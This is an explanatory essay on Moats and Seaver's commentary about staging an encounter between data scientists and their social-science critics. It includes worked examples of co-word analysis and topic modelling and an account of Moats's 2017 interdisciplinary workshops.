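# Moats and Seaver's "You Social Scientists Love Mind Games": an experiment between data scientists and their critics

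## What problem did Moats and Seaver want to solve?

*You Social Scientists Love Mind Games* is a commentary by David Moats and Nick Seaver, who study people who work with data and algorithms. It appeared in *Big Data & Society*, volume 6, issue 1, in March 2019. It is about the uneasy relationship between data scientists and the social scientists who criticise their work. To explore this relationship, Moats and Seaver asked practising data scientists to analyse a body of that criticism with text-analysis tools.

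Moats specialises in Science and Technology Studies (STS) and is Lecturer in Digital Methods at King's College London. He previously held posts at Linköping University in Sweden and the University of Helsinki. Seaver is an anthropologist. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists him as associate professor at Tufts University and director of its program in Science, Technology & Society. He spent several years observing and interviewing American developers of music recommender systems, which suggest songs to listeners. On his Tufts page he contrasts this research with popular critical accounts that "presume that engineers inevitably misunderstand culture". He instead asks what theories of culture the engineers hold.

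Data science uses statistics and computation to draw findings, predictions or products from large datasets. In *Realizing the Potential of Data Science* (2018), a working group of the US National Science Foundation described the discipline as still in its infancy. Different universities housed it with computer science, information science, statistics or management.

Critical algorithm studies is research, mostly by sociologists, anthropologists and media scholars, on the assumptions, politics and effects of algorithms. Seaver and Tarleton Gillespie compiled an online reading list for the field, last updated in December 2016. It groups the literature by concern, such as the biases that algorithms carry or the human judgement and context that automation removes. The list contains little writing by computer scientists because Seaver and Gillespie wanted to catalogue the interest that other disciplines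 had begun to take in algorithms.

STS is an older and wider field that studies how people make scientific knowledge and technology and use them in society. In *What is STS?*, the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society traces the field's roots to the years between the world wars and distinguishes two streams of current research. One is the study of science as a social institution, including what makes a scientific fact credible. The other is the study of the effects and control of technology, including who should take part in decisions about it. Criticism of data science draws on both because it concerns what data can show and what institutions do with them.

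### Four criticisms of data science

In *Critique and Contribute*, Neff, Tanweer and colleagues (2017) condensed the critical literature into four claims about data. They call this literature critical data studies, which is closely related to critical algorithm studies. They paired each claim with a case from their own fieldwork observing data scientists and engineers.

One claim is that data are interpretive, because somebody decides what to count and what to leave out before any analysis begins. For example, a team of academic researchers had the payment records of a transit agency's prepaid cards and wanted to find out whether the service treated different communities fairly. The records left out anyone who paid cash, and the team realised that low-income riders might be more likely to do so. "Ridership" in this dataset meant card users, and nobody knew how well they represented the city.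 One researcher spoke of "making the data less terrible" by showing transit agencies who was missing from the data.

Data also depend on context for their meaning. An oceanographer identified as Rachel was working with measurements from dozens of research cruises when she found that one cruise's readings differed drastically from the rest. Nothing in the dataset explained why. She tracked down a researcher who had been on board and learned that the crew had adjusted an instrument's sensitivity. Nobody had recorded the change because it had not seemed relevant before anyone planned to combine the cruises. Rachel recalibrated the measurements, then worked with the instrument staff so that future changes would be recorded automatically.

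Neff and colleagues used Seaver's earlier work to explain the case. Computing researchers often treat context as extra data that one can write down and attach to a dataset. Many critics hold that context arises in the course of an activity, so no record could capture all of it. Both groups can therefore insist that context matters and still misunderstand each other. Rachel needed a conversation to discover which fact was relevant and a record to preserve it, so she needed both ideas of context.

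The third criticism concerns how data are produced, which involves discussion and guesswork as well as instruments and software. Engineers designing a hospital used standard software from the US Department of Energy to predict how much energy the building would consume. The hospital's owners had set a seemingly ambitious target, but other signs suggested that they cared more about low construction costs. The design team argued over whether the owners understood the target, looked for hints about their priorities, and chose the model's assumptions accordingly. The prediction therefore depended on the team's reading of its client as well as on the software. Neff and colleagues saw this as the way engineers ordinarily work, not as bad engineering.

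Lastly, critics describe data as a medium through which people negotiate values. A team building a route planner for wheelchair users wanted to use OpenStreetMap, which volunteers make and edit. The map recorded sidewalks only as attributes of streets, so no algorithm could plot a route along them. The team set out to change the standard, and interviewed people who use mobility aids, read hundreds of pages of old discussions and consulted local mappers. Some mappers feared that separating sidewalks from named streets would spoil turn-by-turn directions. Wheelchair users disagreed about how much dropped kerbs mattered, and the team realised that it had overlooked people with impaired vision. Each choice about the format favoured some people's experience of the city over other people's.

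These cases come from fieldwork by Neff and colleagues. Two of the researchers spent more than two years inside one of the largest academic data science initiatives in the United States, where the research produced 100 interviews and about 2,450 pages of field notes and memos. The other two belonged to a group that followed three energy modellers across 18 building projects for over 313 hours. In both settings, they found that the people they watched encountered the critics' concerns in their daily work and often discussed them openly. They saw "little evidence of the unreflexive data scientist" who appears in some of the critical literature.

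That finding has limits, most of which the authors state themselves. The teams they studied had unusual freedom and, in the academic projects especially, were far removed from the profit motive that drives most commercial data science. The OpenStreetMap group may have been more thoughtful than most, and even there a couple of members resented the time spent "just talking" when they could have been writing code. The initiative also employed the two ethnographers who studied it, so they had exceptional access but were hardly detached observers. The study establishes that reflective data science exists, but not how common it is.

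### The diagnosis

Qualitative sociologists, anthropologists and social theorists have criticised data science on both epistemological grounds (what it can claim to know) and political ones. Moats and Seaver start from the difficulty of bringing these critics' insights into the practice of data science. They suggest that the difficulty comes partly from assumptions, often unexamined, about how data scientists and their critics can and should relate to each other.

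In the fieldwork of Neff and colleagues, data scientists already worried about missing riders and unrecorded instrument settings. Those worries grew out of the work itself, so a data scientist could share a critic's concern about a dataset and still have no use for the critic's writings. The worries also tended to stay close to the project at hand. Neff and colleagues observed that ethically motivated individuals too often leave the wider effects of their work on organisations and society unaddressed. The critical literature has most to offer on these wider effects.

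In *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, Barocas and Boyd (2017) had already described one assumption of the kind Moats and Seaver have in mind. Critics, they wrote, had come to agree that data scientists do not recognise their own power and so use it carelessly, which implied that only the critics could put things right. The data scientists they interviewed objected that common criticisms lacked technical detail or misunderstood the methods, and were frustrated that critics ignored the careful thinking data scientists already did. Decisions about how to handle incomplete records, what error rate to tolerate, or whether to give up some accuracy for a model one can explain are partly moral, but data scientists tend to talk about them as part of being good at the job. When asked directly about ethics, many replied, "this is not my area."

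An outsider could easily take that reply for indifference. Barocas and Boyd think this is a mistake, and one of their examples is a dispute that carelessness does little to explain. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined risk scores that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the scores, answered that its tool predicted reoffending equally accurately for both groups. Researchers then showed that in most situations a score that is equally accurate in this sense cannot also wrongly label people high risk at the same rate in each group and miss reoffenders at the same rate in each group.

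An invented example shows why. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, the score flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. Since 50 people in that group would not have reoffended, the false alarm rate is 20%. In the second group it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, out of 80 who would not have reoffended, so the rate is 5%. Building the score more carefully would not close this gap, because the gap comes from the different rates of reoffending. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up, and people who disagree about that choice may hold different values.

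Barocas and Boyd also wanted data scientists to be more open about the small choices that shape their systems, and found that the informal networks data scientists turned to for ethical advice were inadequate. One interviewee said he did not answer his critics because social scientists had learned to debate and were rewarded for public essays, while his own peers did not regard such writing as productive. Barocas and Boyd's essay is only three pages long and does not report how many people they interviewed, so it is better evidence that this resentment exists than of how widespread it is.

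The labels "data scientist" and "social scientist" may encourage sweeping judgements. Day (2022), in *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games*, a write-up of the Data Ethics Club's discussion of the article, noted that both labels cover very mixed groups. Many data scientists work in industry, and some social scientists do quantitative research. Moats and Seaver put the word "divide" in quotation marks in their subtitle, and they call for studies that neither hide the tensions between the fields nor take them as given.

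### Earlier meetings between STS and computing

The complaint about careless technologists was already old by 2017. Barocas and Boyd recount that STS scholars in the 1990s attacked AI researchers' efforts to reproduce human behaviour in software. Expert systems, programs meant to stand in for a specialist's judgement, routinely failed, and the critics blamed developers for not understanding the social settings in which people would use them. At the end of the decade, Mark Ackerman offered a more charitable explanation. He described a gap between what designers know they must support socially and what they can support technically, which would remain however much the researchers cared.

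Relations were not always hostile. Ribes (2019), in *STS, Meet Data Science, Once Again*, recalls that anthropologists and psychoanalysts took part in the meetings that shaped cybernetics, the mid-century science of feedback and control. Lucy Suchman and Julian Orr later did influential social research at PARC, Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. In 2003 a National Science Foundation panel set out a programme for shared scientific computing, known as cyberinfrastructure, and gave social scientists a role in it. As a doctoral student, Ribes joined one of the resulting projects, a network for the earth sciences, where the developers sometimes called him "our social scientist".

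The possessive points to his worry. Social scientists on such projects were there to describe the scientific communities and help them collaborate, which risked turning their field into a "service science" for other people's goals. Some STS ideas were readily taken up in these conditions. Susan Leigh Star's "boundary object" is something several groups can use together without agreeing about what it means, and software designers have cited the concept as a direct influence on systems for collaboration. It solved a problem they already had. Criticism of what data science can know, or of whom it harms, has no such ready use, which may be one reason it has been taken up less easily.

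Ribes also saw that some data science projects had taken up the language of bias, inclusion and social justice. These concerns went well beyond the organisational help that people building cyberinfrastructure had wanted. His main example is the eScience Institute at the University of Washington, which had a working group for the social study of data science and an ethnographer among its leaders. *Critique and Contribute* lists the same institute as one author's affiliation, so two of the more hopeful accounts of the relationship rely partly on the same campus.

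Social scientists thus had two familiar roles in data science: the critic who judges from outside and the specialist who helps a project run. Moats and Seaver drew on recent STS work on interventions, in which researchers change or stage a situation to learn from what happens. Their exercise reversed the usual direction of study by asking data scientists to analyse their critics.

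## What were the data scientists asked to do, and how did people respond?

Moats and Seaver asked the data scientists to use tools including co-word analysis, which maps a collection of texts by counting which terms appear in the same texts, and topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. According to their abstract, the exercise was meant to provoke discussion of both the critical texts and "the possible limits of such analyses".

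The tools suited that aim because both turn an argument into counts of words, and critics often object that data lose the context that gives them meaning. A data scientist who found the resulting picture of the literature thin would have seen for themselves what the critics object to.

This account of the exercise relies on the paper's abstract and the Data Ethics Club's published notes. Neither gives the number of participants or the size of the corpus, or identifies who said the words in the title. The discussion questions that Data Ethics Club (2022) circulated before its meeting refer to a first and a second attempt, and to an email from Seaver.

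### Experiment as intervention

Moats and Seaver set out to "stage an encounter" between data scientists and their critics, and their commentary reflects on how they planned it and how people responded. Although the subtitle contains the word "experimenting", they did not run a controlled trial or measure an effect on anyone's practice.

The exercise was an intervention in the STS sense. In *Interventions with Data*, a report on workshops he ran in 2017, Moats (2018) justified such work by arguing that researchers may learn something different about automated analysis when they try to use it, and sometimes fail, than when they describe how other people use it.

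Asking data scientists to process their own critics as data resembles the breaching experiments of the 1960s, in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel staged artificial social situations to expose assumptions that people normally take for granted. This similarly odd request could bring out assumptions that an ordinary collaboration would leave unspoken.

Blok (2020), in *Why (and how to) experiment with digital social data?*, objected that some STS researchers use "intervention" too loosely. All social research affects the world it studies to some degree, so the word risks covering all of it. Blok would reserve "experimental" for work in which researchers partly control and partly contain a situation, observe it closely, and try to provoke something vivid or surprising. He was criticizing the sociologist Noortje Marres and researchers with similar approaches, not Moats and Seaver. Their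 exercise fits his definition fairly well, since they set an unusual task and watched what happened.

A harder problem is that almost any response would have counted as a result, because enthusiasm, refusal and confusion would each have revealed some assumption about how the fields relate. The exercise could show that certain assumptions exist, but it was poorly suited to showing how common they are or what would change them.

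### How co-word analysis works

Co-word analysis came out of STS itself. *Knowledge Discovery Through Co-Word Analysis* (He, 1999) credits the method's development to a 1980s collaboration between a sociology centre at the École des Mines in Paris and the French national research organisation CNRS. The method's inventors held that scientists use texts to win support for their view of the world, so an analyst can follow a field's development through its texts.

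The method depends on three assumptions: authors choose technical terms carefully, they use two terms in the same article because they see a real relationship between the things the terms refer to, and a connection that enough authors make probably matters to the field.

Suppose a corpus consists of these five invented abstracts, each one sentence long:

1. Hiring algorithms reproduce bias, and transparency would reduce it.
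2. Transparency has not reduced the bias of sentencing algorithms.
3. Lending algorithms showed no bias in our audit.
4. Developers of music algorithms hold their own theories of culture.
5. Demands for transparency ignore the culture of the office.

The analyst picks four terms and counts the abstracts that contain each one, treating singular and plural as the same word. "Algorithm" appears in four abstracts, "bias" and "transparency" in three each, and "culture" in two. The analyst then counts the abstracts that contain both terms of each pair.

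Raw counts would favour common words, which turn up alongside everything. Many analysts therefore use the equivalence index, which He also calls "strength":

link strength = c_ij² / (c_i × c_j)

Here c_ij is the number of texts containing both terms, and c_i and c_j are the numbers of texts containing each term. The result ranges from 0, when the terms never appear together, to 1, when they always do. It is the proportion of texts with the first term that also contain the second, multiplied by the proportion of texts with the second that also contain the first. Three of the four abstracts that mention algorithms also mention bias, and all three that mention bias also mention algorithms, so the strength of that link is 3/4 × 3/3, or 0.75.

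| Pair of terms | Abstracts with both | Calculation | Link strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithm, bias | 3 | 3² / (4 × 3) | 0.75 |
| bias, transparency | 2 | 2² / (3 × 3) | 0.44 |
| algorithm, transparency | 2 | 2² / (4 × 3) | 0.33 |
| transparency, culture | 1 | 1² / (3 × 2) | 0.17 |
| algorithm, culture | 1 | 1² / (4 × 2) | 0.13 |
| bias, culture | 0 | 0² / (3 × 2) | 0 |

"Transparency" appears twice with "bias" and twice with "algorithm", but its link with "bias" is stronger because "bias" is the rarer word. Researchers still use the index. *Scientific Map of Artificial Intelligence in Communication (2004-2024)* (2025) applies it to the keywords of research articles.

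On a map of this corpus, "algorithm", "bias" and "transparency" would form a tight triangle. A reader could reasonably conclude that the literature connects these ideas, but couldn't tell what it says about them. The first abstract recommends transparency as a remedy for bias and the second reports that it failed, yet both add one to the same count. The third reports no bias, but it still raises the link between "algorithm" and "bias" from 0.67 to 0.75.

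This is a serious loss for a corpus of criticism, because much of what critics write is about ideas they reject. An article attacking the claim that data are objective may use the word "objective" as often as one defending it. *Scientometrics and Science Studies* (2015) makes the general point that a word's meaning can depend on its position in a sentence and its function in an argument, neither of which a co-word map records.

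The map also shows "culture" as one thing, although the fourth abstract is about music and the fifth is about an office. In *Measuring the Meaning of Words in Contexts*, Leydesdorff and Hellsten (2006) studied this problem in public controversies over genetically modified food and stem cells. They argued that words get their meaning from sentences, and sentences from the contexts in which people use them, so the same word may mean different things to scientists and to the public. Data scientists and their critics could easily mean different things by "bias".

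Analysts also have to decide which links are strong enough to draw. If the cut-off in the example were 0.3, "culture" would lose all its links and the map would barely reflect two of the five abstracts. In one common procedure, the analyst starts a cluster with the strongest link and adds weaker ones until the cluster has ten words, then begins another. The ten-word limit is a convention, and a different limit would produce a different map.

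Early maps also had a weakness that researchers called the "indexer effect". They relied on keywords that professional indexers had assigned to articles, so they could reflect the indexers' idea of a field more than the scientists' own. Taking words directly from the texts avoids this problem, but still leaves out the arguments in which the words appeared.

Co-word analysis works better as a guide to reading. He describes a study of patents in which the term "enzyme" was central to the 1980 map but absent from the 1981 map. The map showed the researcher where to look, and when he examined the patents more closely, he traced the change to a small number that had introduced new interests and rearranged the connections between existing ones.

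### How topic modelling works

Topic modelling assumes that a document can be about several things at once. A topic, in this technical sense, is a set of probabilities, one for every word in the corpus. In an invented topic about discrimination, "bias" and "race" would have high probabilities and "melody" a very low one. In another topic, "wage" and "employer" might have high probabilities. The model could then describe an article on hiring software as 70% the first topic and 30% the second.

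The computer searches for a set of topics, and a mixture of them for each document, that together best match the words in the corpus. Nobody gives it the topics in advance. Standard models ignore the order of the words. A person then reads the most probable words in each topic and decides whether the topic is about anything and, if so, what.

The analyst has to choose how many topics the computer should find. Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues (2020), in *How We Do Things With Words*, compare this number to the scale of a map or the magnification of a microscope. A small number gives a broad overview, and a large one picks out finer detail. They reject the idea that a corpus has one right number of topics. In a corpus of writing on algorithms, a model with few topics might put all discussion of discrimination in one topic, while a model with many might separate discrimination in policing from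 discrimination in hiring.

Some of the patterns a model finds have little to do with ideas. Nguyen and colleagues mention topics consisting of common French words, or of fragments of words hyphenated at the end of a line. Analysts usually remove very common words first, which also requires judgement. "Prisoner" would be an interesting word in most collections, but it adds nothing in court records that are all about prisoners. "Algorithm" might be just as unhelpful in a corpus of critical algorithm studies.

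### A comparison of the two methods

In principle, one could check a topic model against a co-word map of the same texts. Leydesdorff and Nerghes (2015), in *Co-word Maps and Topic Modeling*, did this with 687 documents found by searching Google Scholar for "Leiden ranking" or "Leiden rankings" (the Leiden ranking is a ranking of universities). Apart from two stray Italian words, the 56 frequent words in their co-word map formed three recognisable groups: global university rankings, the statistical analysis of publications, and the effects of rankings on research.

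They then set a topic model to produce five topics and took the ten most probable words from each. The results confused them. "University", "ranking" and "Leiden" were in different topics, and some lists included foreign function words such as "los" and "und".

Leydesdorff and Nerghes could compare 39 words across the two results. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.240. The p-value was 0.811, which means that chance alone would often produce an association at least this strong. They found no reliable association, but this doesn't show that there is none, particularly with so few words, so they overstate the finding when they call the results "significantly uncorrelated".

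An earlier step in the study strengthens the evidence for the mismatch. Leydesdorff and Nerghes analysed a single text, the Leiden Manifesto on research metrics, and grouped its words with two different co-word programs. The two groupings were almost identical (Cramér's V = 0.959), while the topic model's grouping again had no significant association with either. The topic model did better at sorting the manifesto's 26 paragraphs, and its grouping of them was significantly associated with that of a more traditional statistical method. A model can therefore sort texts fairly sensibly even if its lists of words are hard to interpret.

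Leydesdorff and Nerghes acknowledge that their comparison probably favoured co-word analysis. They chose the number of topics partly from the co-word results and left most of the topic model's settings at their defaults, without testing or tuning it as a specialist would. They also could not rule out that topic models work better on larger collections. Their study shows that an analyst's choice of tool can change the apparent structure of a modest corpus, but it does not establish which method is better.

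Running the same tool again may not settle the matter, because topic modelling starts from a random point and two runs can differ. An analyst may be tempted to rerun it until the result looks right, and Leydesdorff and Nerghes warn that people can almost always find a meaning in a group of words after the fact. This would have been a serious problem if Moats and Seaver had wanted an accurate summary of the critical literature, but they wanted an argument about what such summaries can show, so two conflicting summaries of the same texts could have been useful.

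### What the responses revealed

Moats and Seaver's main finding was that responses from both data scientists and qualitative social scientists revealed some of the tensions between the two fields' views of what research should do and what makes it good. Only the data scientists were asked to analyse the corpus, but the critics' assumptions came under scrutiny too.

How far one can trust this finding depends partly on whether the task was fair. The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group whose members include data scientists and social scientists, debated this on 9 February 2022. According to Day, some participants thought the exercise paid too little attention to what data scientists do, which is to answer specific questions with quantitative methods. The data scientists did not seem to have any way to succeed.

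That objection is damaging because people who have no way to do a task well may be irritated by the task itself, and an observer could mistake their irritation for a disagreement between disciplines. A narrower question, such as whether legal scholars and anthropologists mean the same thing by "bias", might have let participants judge their own progress. But they might also have answered it without ever discussing the limits of the tools.

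Data scientists may also have found the lack of a clear goal stranger than Moats and Seaver did. Nguyen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often judge a model by comparing its output with labels that people have already supplied and that count as correct. Many social and cultural concepts have no such labels because scholars disagree about the definitions, and a topic model of critical literature can't be scored this way.

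Some club members suggested observing data scientists at work before designing an exercise for them. They also wanted to hear more about the power imbalances between data scientists and social scientists, which the article mentions but does not develop. According to Day's notes, this matters partly because people in technical fields are expected to know the answer and sound certain, even when they do not know. Admitting confusion about a topic model in front of critics could therefore be riskier for a data scientist than for an anthropologist. The organisers also held some power, since they had set the task.

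The club also defended the exercise as a very early pilot study, which had value whatever the analysis produced if the aim was to start a conversation. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but it sets a much lower standard, because many activities can start a conversation. The club itself suggested that the data scientists could simply have read the papers and discussed them.

Day lists eight attendees, six of them from the University of Bristol, and explains that "we" in the notes means "someone at Data Ethics Club", so any of these criticisms may have come from a single person. People who join a data ethics club in their own time are probably also more willing than most to read social science.

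There is some evidence against the reading proposal. Francien Dechesne, a philosopher of technology, had tried running interdisciplinary workshops where people read articles together. Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) recount in *Making problems* that the discussion soon got stuck on details. Dechesne later took part in a focus group for their project on mapping AI ethics research. Participants spent much of the time criticising the maps, but she thought the maps had prompted a somewhat productive discussion of the differences between disciplines.

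Her experience suggests that a flawed picture of a literature can give people more to talk about than the literature itself. But this is only one person's experience, and Moats and colleagues do not report how many workshops she ran or what the groups read. She also joined their team and co-authored the article. Unlike participants in the 2019 exercise, the members of her focus group discussed maps that other people had made. They could criticize the maps without having to make one, which avoids the club's complaint that the data scientists had no way to succeed.

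## Why do data scientists and their critics misunderstand each other?

Moats and Seaver have each offered an explanation in their other work. Seaver looks at what the two groups mean by "algorithm", and Moats looks at the standards they use to judge each other's research. Both think the critics are partly responsible for the misunderstanding.

### What counts as an algorithm

Introductory computer science courses define an algorithm as a sequence of well-defined operations, something like a recipe. Seaver said in a Social Science Space interview, *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), that this definition helps some computer scientists work out how efficiently a procedure runs on a given kind of data. The definition leaves out the engineers who choose one procedure over another, decide how to represent the data and sometimes make mistakes in the code. Critics want to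 know about these people and how their systems affect everyone else.

A computer scientist may use "the algorithm" to mean a sorting procedure, while an anthropologist may use it to mean a whole service. For example, if a music service ranks songs by how much it expects a listener to enjoy them, the computer scientist can compare two ways of sorting the list by counting the steps each one takes. The anthropologist may want to know who decided that playing a song to the end means enjoying it.

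Seaver starts from the view that an algorithm is whatever someone says it is. He gives the example of a dating site whose users have mistaken ideas about how it matches people. They change their behaviour to suit those ideas, and the engineers then have to adjust the system. A definition that covered only the code would miss how the users' mistake had changed the system.

Such a loose definition is a problem because two people can both be right while talking about different things. Drawing on an earlier article by Seaver, Carrigan (2019) notes in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* that social scientists who write about algorithms often mean larger processes that contain an algorithm. They could avoid some arguments by saying "recommendation system" instead. *Keyword* (2016), an entry on "algorithm" in a vocabulary of digital terms, concedes that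 social scientists are more ready to announce the impact of algorithms than to say what algorithms are.

Competing definitions probably do not fully explain the misunderstanding, though, because technical people do not all use the word in the textbook sense either. *Algorithms and Automation*, an introduction to the topic, notes that scholars still disagree about the technical definition. It also quotes Grigori, a data scientist in Moscow, who said that even a really good recipe "isn't a bakery". Grigori evidently saw the difference between a procedure and the organisation that uses it.

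Seaver thinks the disagreement lasts because people use definitions to exclude outsiders. Engineers can use "algorithm" loosely among themselves, but they may take the same usage by an anthropologist as a sign of ignorance. Anthropologists can exclude engineers in the same way with "culture", but not on equal terms, because technical experts have far more social and economic prestige. Some critics have responded by going back to the textbook definition of "algorithm", even though it suits their questions badly.

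The word "fair" causes similar trouble in AI ethics, where computer scientists' mathematical definitions may not match those of lawyers, philosophers or the public. Moats and colleagues argue that these differences can help researchers see a problem in a new way. They reject the assumption, which they say is widespread in policy reports, that the disciplines must settle their differences before they can make progress. Even clear definitions may not settle such differences, as the dispute over the Broward County risk scores showed.

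### Judging data science as if it were ethnography

In *Rethinking the 'Great Divide'*, Moats (2021) cites the 2019 article and doubts that criticism of their methods has had much effect on data scientists. He suggests this may be because critics implicitly compare data science with ethnography, the close study of people through observation and conversation. A model that ignores detail fails by that standard, even though the value of a computational method may lie in its simplicity and abstraction.

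For example, an ethnographer who spends a year on a hospital ward may learn why its patients rarely complain. A table of complaints from 200 hospitals can't explain that, but it might show that one hospital receives ten times as many complaints as its neighbours. It makes little sense to criticise the table for lacking the detail of the ward, or the ethnographer for visiting only one hospital.

This explanation covers only some of the criticism. Moats accepts that critics have drawn needed attention to the politics and effects of automated systems. If a risk score wrongly labels someone as dangerous, that person's complaint does not depend on anyone's preference for ethnography.

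Seaver's (2018) *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* may explain why critics would choose such an unhelpful comparison. He argues that anthropologists had accepted a ready-made role as the opposite of computing, offering the small-scale against the large-scale and the human against the computer. He calls this role the "analog slot" and objects that it makes the people who build algorithms hard to see.

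Brad, an engineer who built automatic playlists at a music recommendation company, tested changes by listening to the results. If a result sounded good, he asked a teammate to listen, then the rest of the team, then the whole company and small groups of users. A critic who assumed that engineers follow only technical and economic logic would miss how much the system depended on their taste. Brad's job may be unusually suited to this argument, since an engineer who works on credit scores can't judge them by taste in the same way.

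### Irony and humour

Moats borrows his idea of irony from the sociologist Steve Woolgar, who pointed out in 1983 that sociologists of science showed that scientists construct their accounts of reality, but did not apply the same analysis to their own accounts.

An ethnographer might argue that a streaming company's measure of "engagement" merely reflects what its engineers chose to count. Her evidence comes from field notes, which reflect whom she chose to follow and what she chose to write down. If she distrusts the measure because of the engineers' choices but presents her notes as a plain record, she is being ironic in Woolgar's sense.

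Most ethnographers would readily admit that their notes are partial. Woolgar argued that they tend to forget this when they need readers to believe them, and he thought some of this forgetting was unavoidable. The ethnographer may still be right about the measure, but the engineers have less reason to listen if she holds them to a standard she does not apply to herself.

The philosopher Isabelle Stengers recommended "humour" instead, meaning that people who study science should recognise that they belong to the history they are describing and let their own identity be at risk. Teun Zuiderent-Jerak, a researcher Moats describes, comes close to this. While working in a hospital, he turned some of his ideas into flow charts and economic models that made more sense to the people he was studying. Their reactions taught him about their values, and he also came to rethink his own discipline's resistance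 to standardisation.

### The settlement

Moats argues that criticising data scientists from outside and collaborating politely with them both belong to a "settlement" in which neither discipline has to change. The critics keep away from the tools, while the collaborators take on safe roles, such as ethicist, science communicator or spokesperson for users, and leave the technical design to others.

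Projects that mix statistics with interviews or observation often give each method its own team or phase. Moats worries that "complementarity", which treats ethnography and data science as separate but equally necessary, also keeps them apart. Under these arrangements, anthropologists are unlikely to find new uses for quantitative tools, and computer scientists are unlikely to build social scientists' criticisms into their own tools.

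Dividing work this way makes sense because people usually do best at what they have trained for. Moats grants that such arrangements may be very effective, perhaps because they leave philosophical disagreements alone. But he objects that they prevent more radical combinations, which are hard to study because they rarely happen. He therefore tried to create the conditions for some.

### The 2017 workshops

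In 2017 Moats and others at Linköping University ran three three-day workshops on political micro-targeting (tailoring campaign messages to narrow groups of voters), health data and academic rankings. The format came from hackathons, where small teams build something in two or three days. Programmers usually set the limits of what a hackathon team attempts, so Moats invited mostly people who called themselves non-technical, encouraged them to use the tools themselves, and had them discuss the problem before anyone mentioned data or software.

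The workshops on micro-targeting and rankings each had twelve participants, and the one on health had thirteen. Participants came from fields including STS, anthropology, media studies, medical sociology and medicine, with some from computer science, information systems and library science. Woolgar took part in two of the workshops, according to the participant lists in Moats's draft project report.

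Moats analyses one team from each workshop. At the rankings workshop, a team of four wanted to know whether software could detect how institutions react to being measured. One member was an expert in scientometrics, the statistical study of research publications, and the others had backgrounds in STS. The team made co-word maps of articles about research assessment, one for economics journals and one for sociology journals. The expert soon became the team's technical support, running searches that the others suggested. The team found the maps confusing and could not use them to trace the words back to the articles they came from.

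Moats asked the team whether they should accept the database's division between economics and sociology. He later regretted the question because it split the team. The expert and one other member made a new map that combined the two disciplines, while the rest read articles. The readers concluded that economists saw flawed measurements as a technical problem, while most sociologists saw measurement as a threat to academic work. But on the combined map, the journals grouped around particular evaluation techniques, with no clear line between the disciplines.

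The readers had kept the economics and sociology articles in separate batches, which made it easier to confirm what they already suspected. They could have used their reading to improve the map, but did not think of it. Everyone stayed respectful, and nobody had to question their own way of working. Participants said afterwards that they had remained "in their silos".

The micro-targeting workshop mostly attracted researchers from Amsterdam and Copenhagen who already used digital tools in STS. One team, an anthropologist and a more technical STS scholar, used public records of US and British campaign spending to link each payer to the companies it had paid. They found "Facebook" spelled 23 different ways. For at least four or five hours, one of them brought up similar names while the other searched the web to see whether they belonged to the same company. They were uneasy about these decisions,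 especially those involving subsidiaries, but they needed something to present.

Their map had two main clusters. One consisted mostly of US Democratic campaigns and their suppliers, and the other contained the Republicans, several large technology companies and most of the major British payers. The technical member warned the audience that these were "the clusters according to this algorithm" and clicked through other settings, which rearranged the network.

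This was an unusually candid way to present a result. But Moats noticed that the map had surprised people because many of them had apparently assumed, without saying so before they saw it, that British politics was closer to the American left. The team had paid closer attention to the assumptions in the data than to their own. Since the clusters changed with the settings, the map was weak evidence against this assumption, but it did reveal it.

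The health workshop brought together health researchers, former doctors and nurses, medical sociologists, and specialists in health insurance and digital health. A team of three ethnographers had a month of anonymous patient feedback from a website. They wanted to automate the approach of the sociologist Dorothy Smith. She studied how texts lead readers towards a judgement, for example by contrasting two statements so that one seems good and the other bad.

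Moats asked them to read some of the feedback by hand first, while "thinking like a computer". They soon saw that "the nurse" might refer to several people in one story. They also saw that much of the meaning depended on the order of events and on what patients left out, which the text-analysis tools of the time handled badly. Whenever someone suggested a tool, they found something important that it would miss.

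By the second day the mood was low. At a feedback session a computer scientist asked, "Why don't we just focus on things we can quantify?" Moats admits that she was right if the aim was to mock up a tool or get a quick view of difficult data, which he had been deliberately resisting. The draft report has what seems to be the same remark, but there the speaker begins by saying that time is short. In that version, the question is at least as much about the deadline as about what makes good research, though without that context it could easily be heard as contempt for qualitative research.

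Moats suggested that the ethnographers start from an existing method and improve it. He chose sentiment analysis, which in its simplest form gives words scores from -5 (negative) to +5 (positive) and adds them up. This can produce bad errors, such as scoring "I could murder a pizza" as extremely negative. The team made its own list, which scored words by how general they were. "Nurse" scored 1, "hospital" 6 and "NHS", Britain's public health service, 10. The scores could help sort the stories by whether patients held individuals or institutions responsible.

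The ethnographers joked about how absurd the numbers were, but they had started designing a computational method. The medical professionals and computer scientists in the room seemed intrigued. Moats considers this response the most surprising of the three, but acknowledges that the team did not pursue the method long enough to produce defensible knowledge.

He found irony in this team too. Its members treated their own reading of a story as more real than a computer's version of it, though in another setting they might have objected that the story itself was only a partial account of life in a hospital.

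These episodes are better evidence about the critics than about data scientists. As Moats describes them, none of the three teams included a computer scientist, and the question about quantifying is nearly all he reports from a computer scientist. He organised the workshops, intervened in them and chose which episodes to write about, and he calls his accounts "partial and interested". The episodes show that sympathetic qualitative researchers can fall into irony when they use these tools. One could test whether data scientists do something similar by asking them to carry out some ethnography and seeing what they found wrong with it.

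### Rival explanations

In *Rethinking the great divide*, a 2018 conference abstract, Moats traces the tensions between quantitative and qualitative researchers to everyday practice rather than to the incompatible ideas of knowledge that are commonly blamed. The workshops partly support him. Both members of the campaign-spending team counted and interpreted, and participants rarely used the words "quantitative" and "qualitative" except when they switched from one activity to the other. But the health team had run into a real difference between methods, since a list of the nouns in a complaint does not record what the patient left unsaid, no matter who compiles it.

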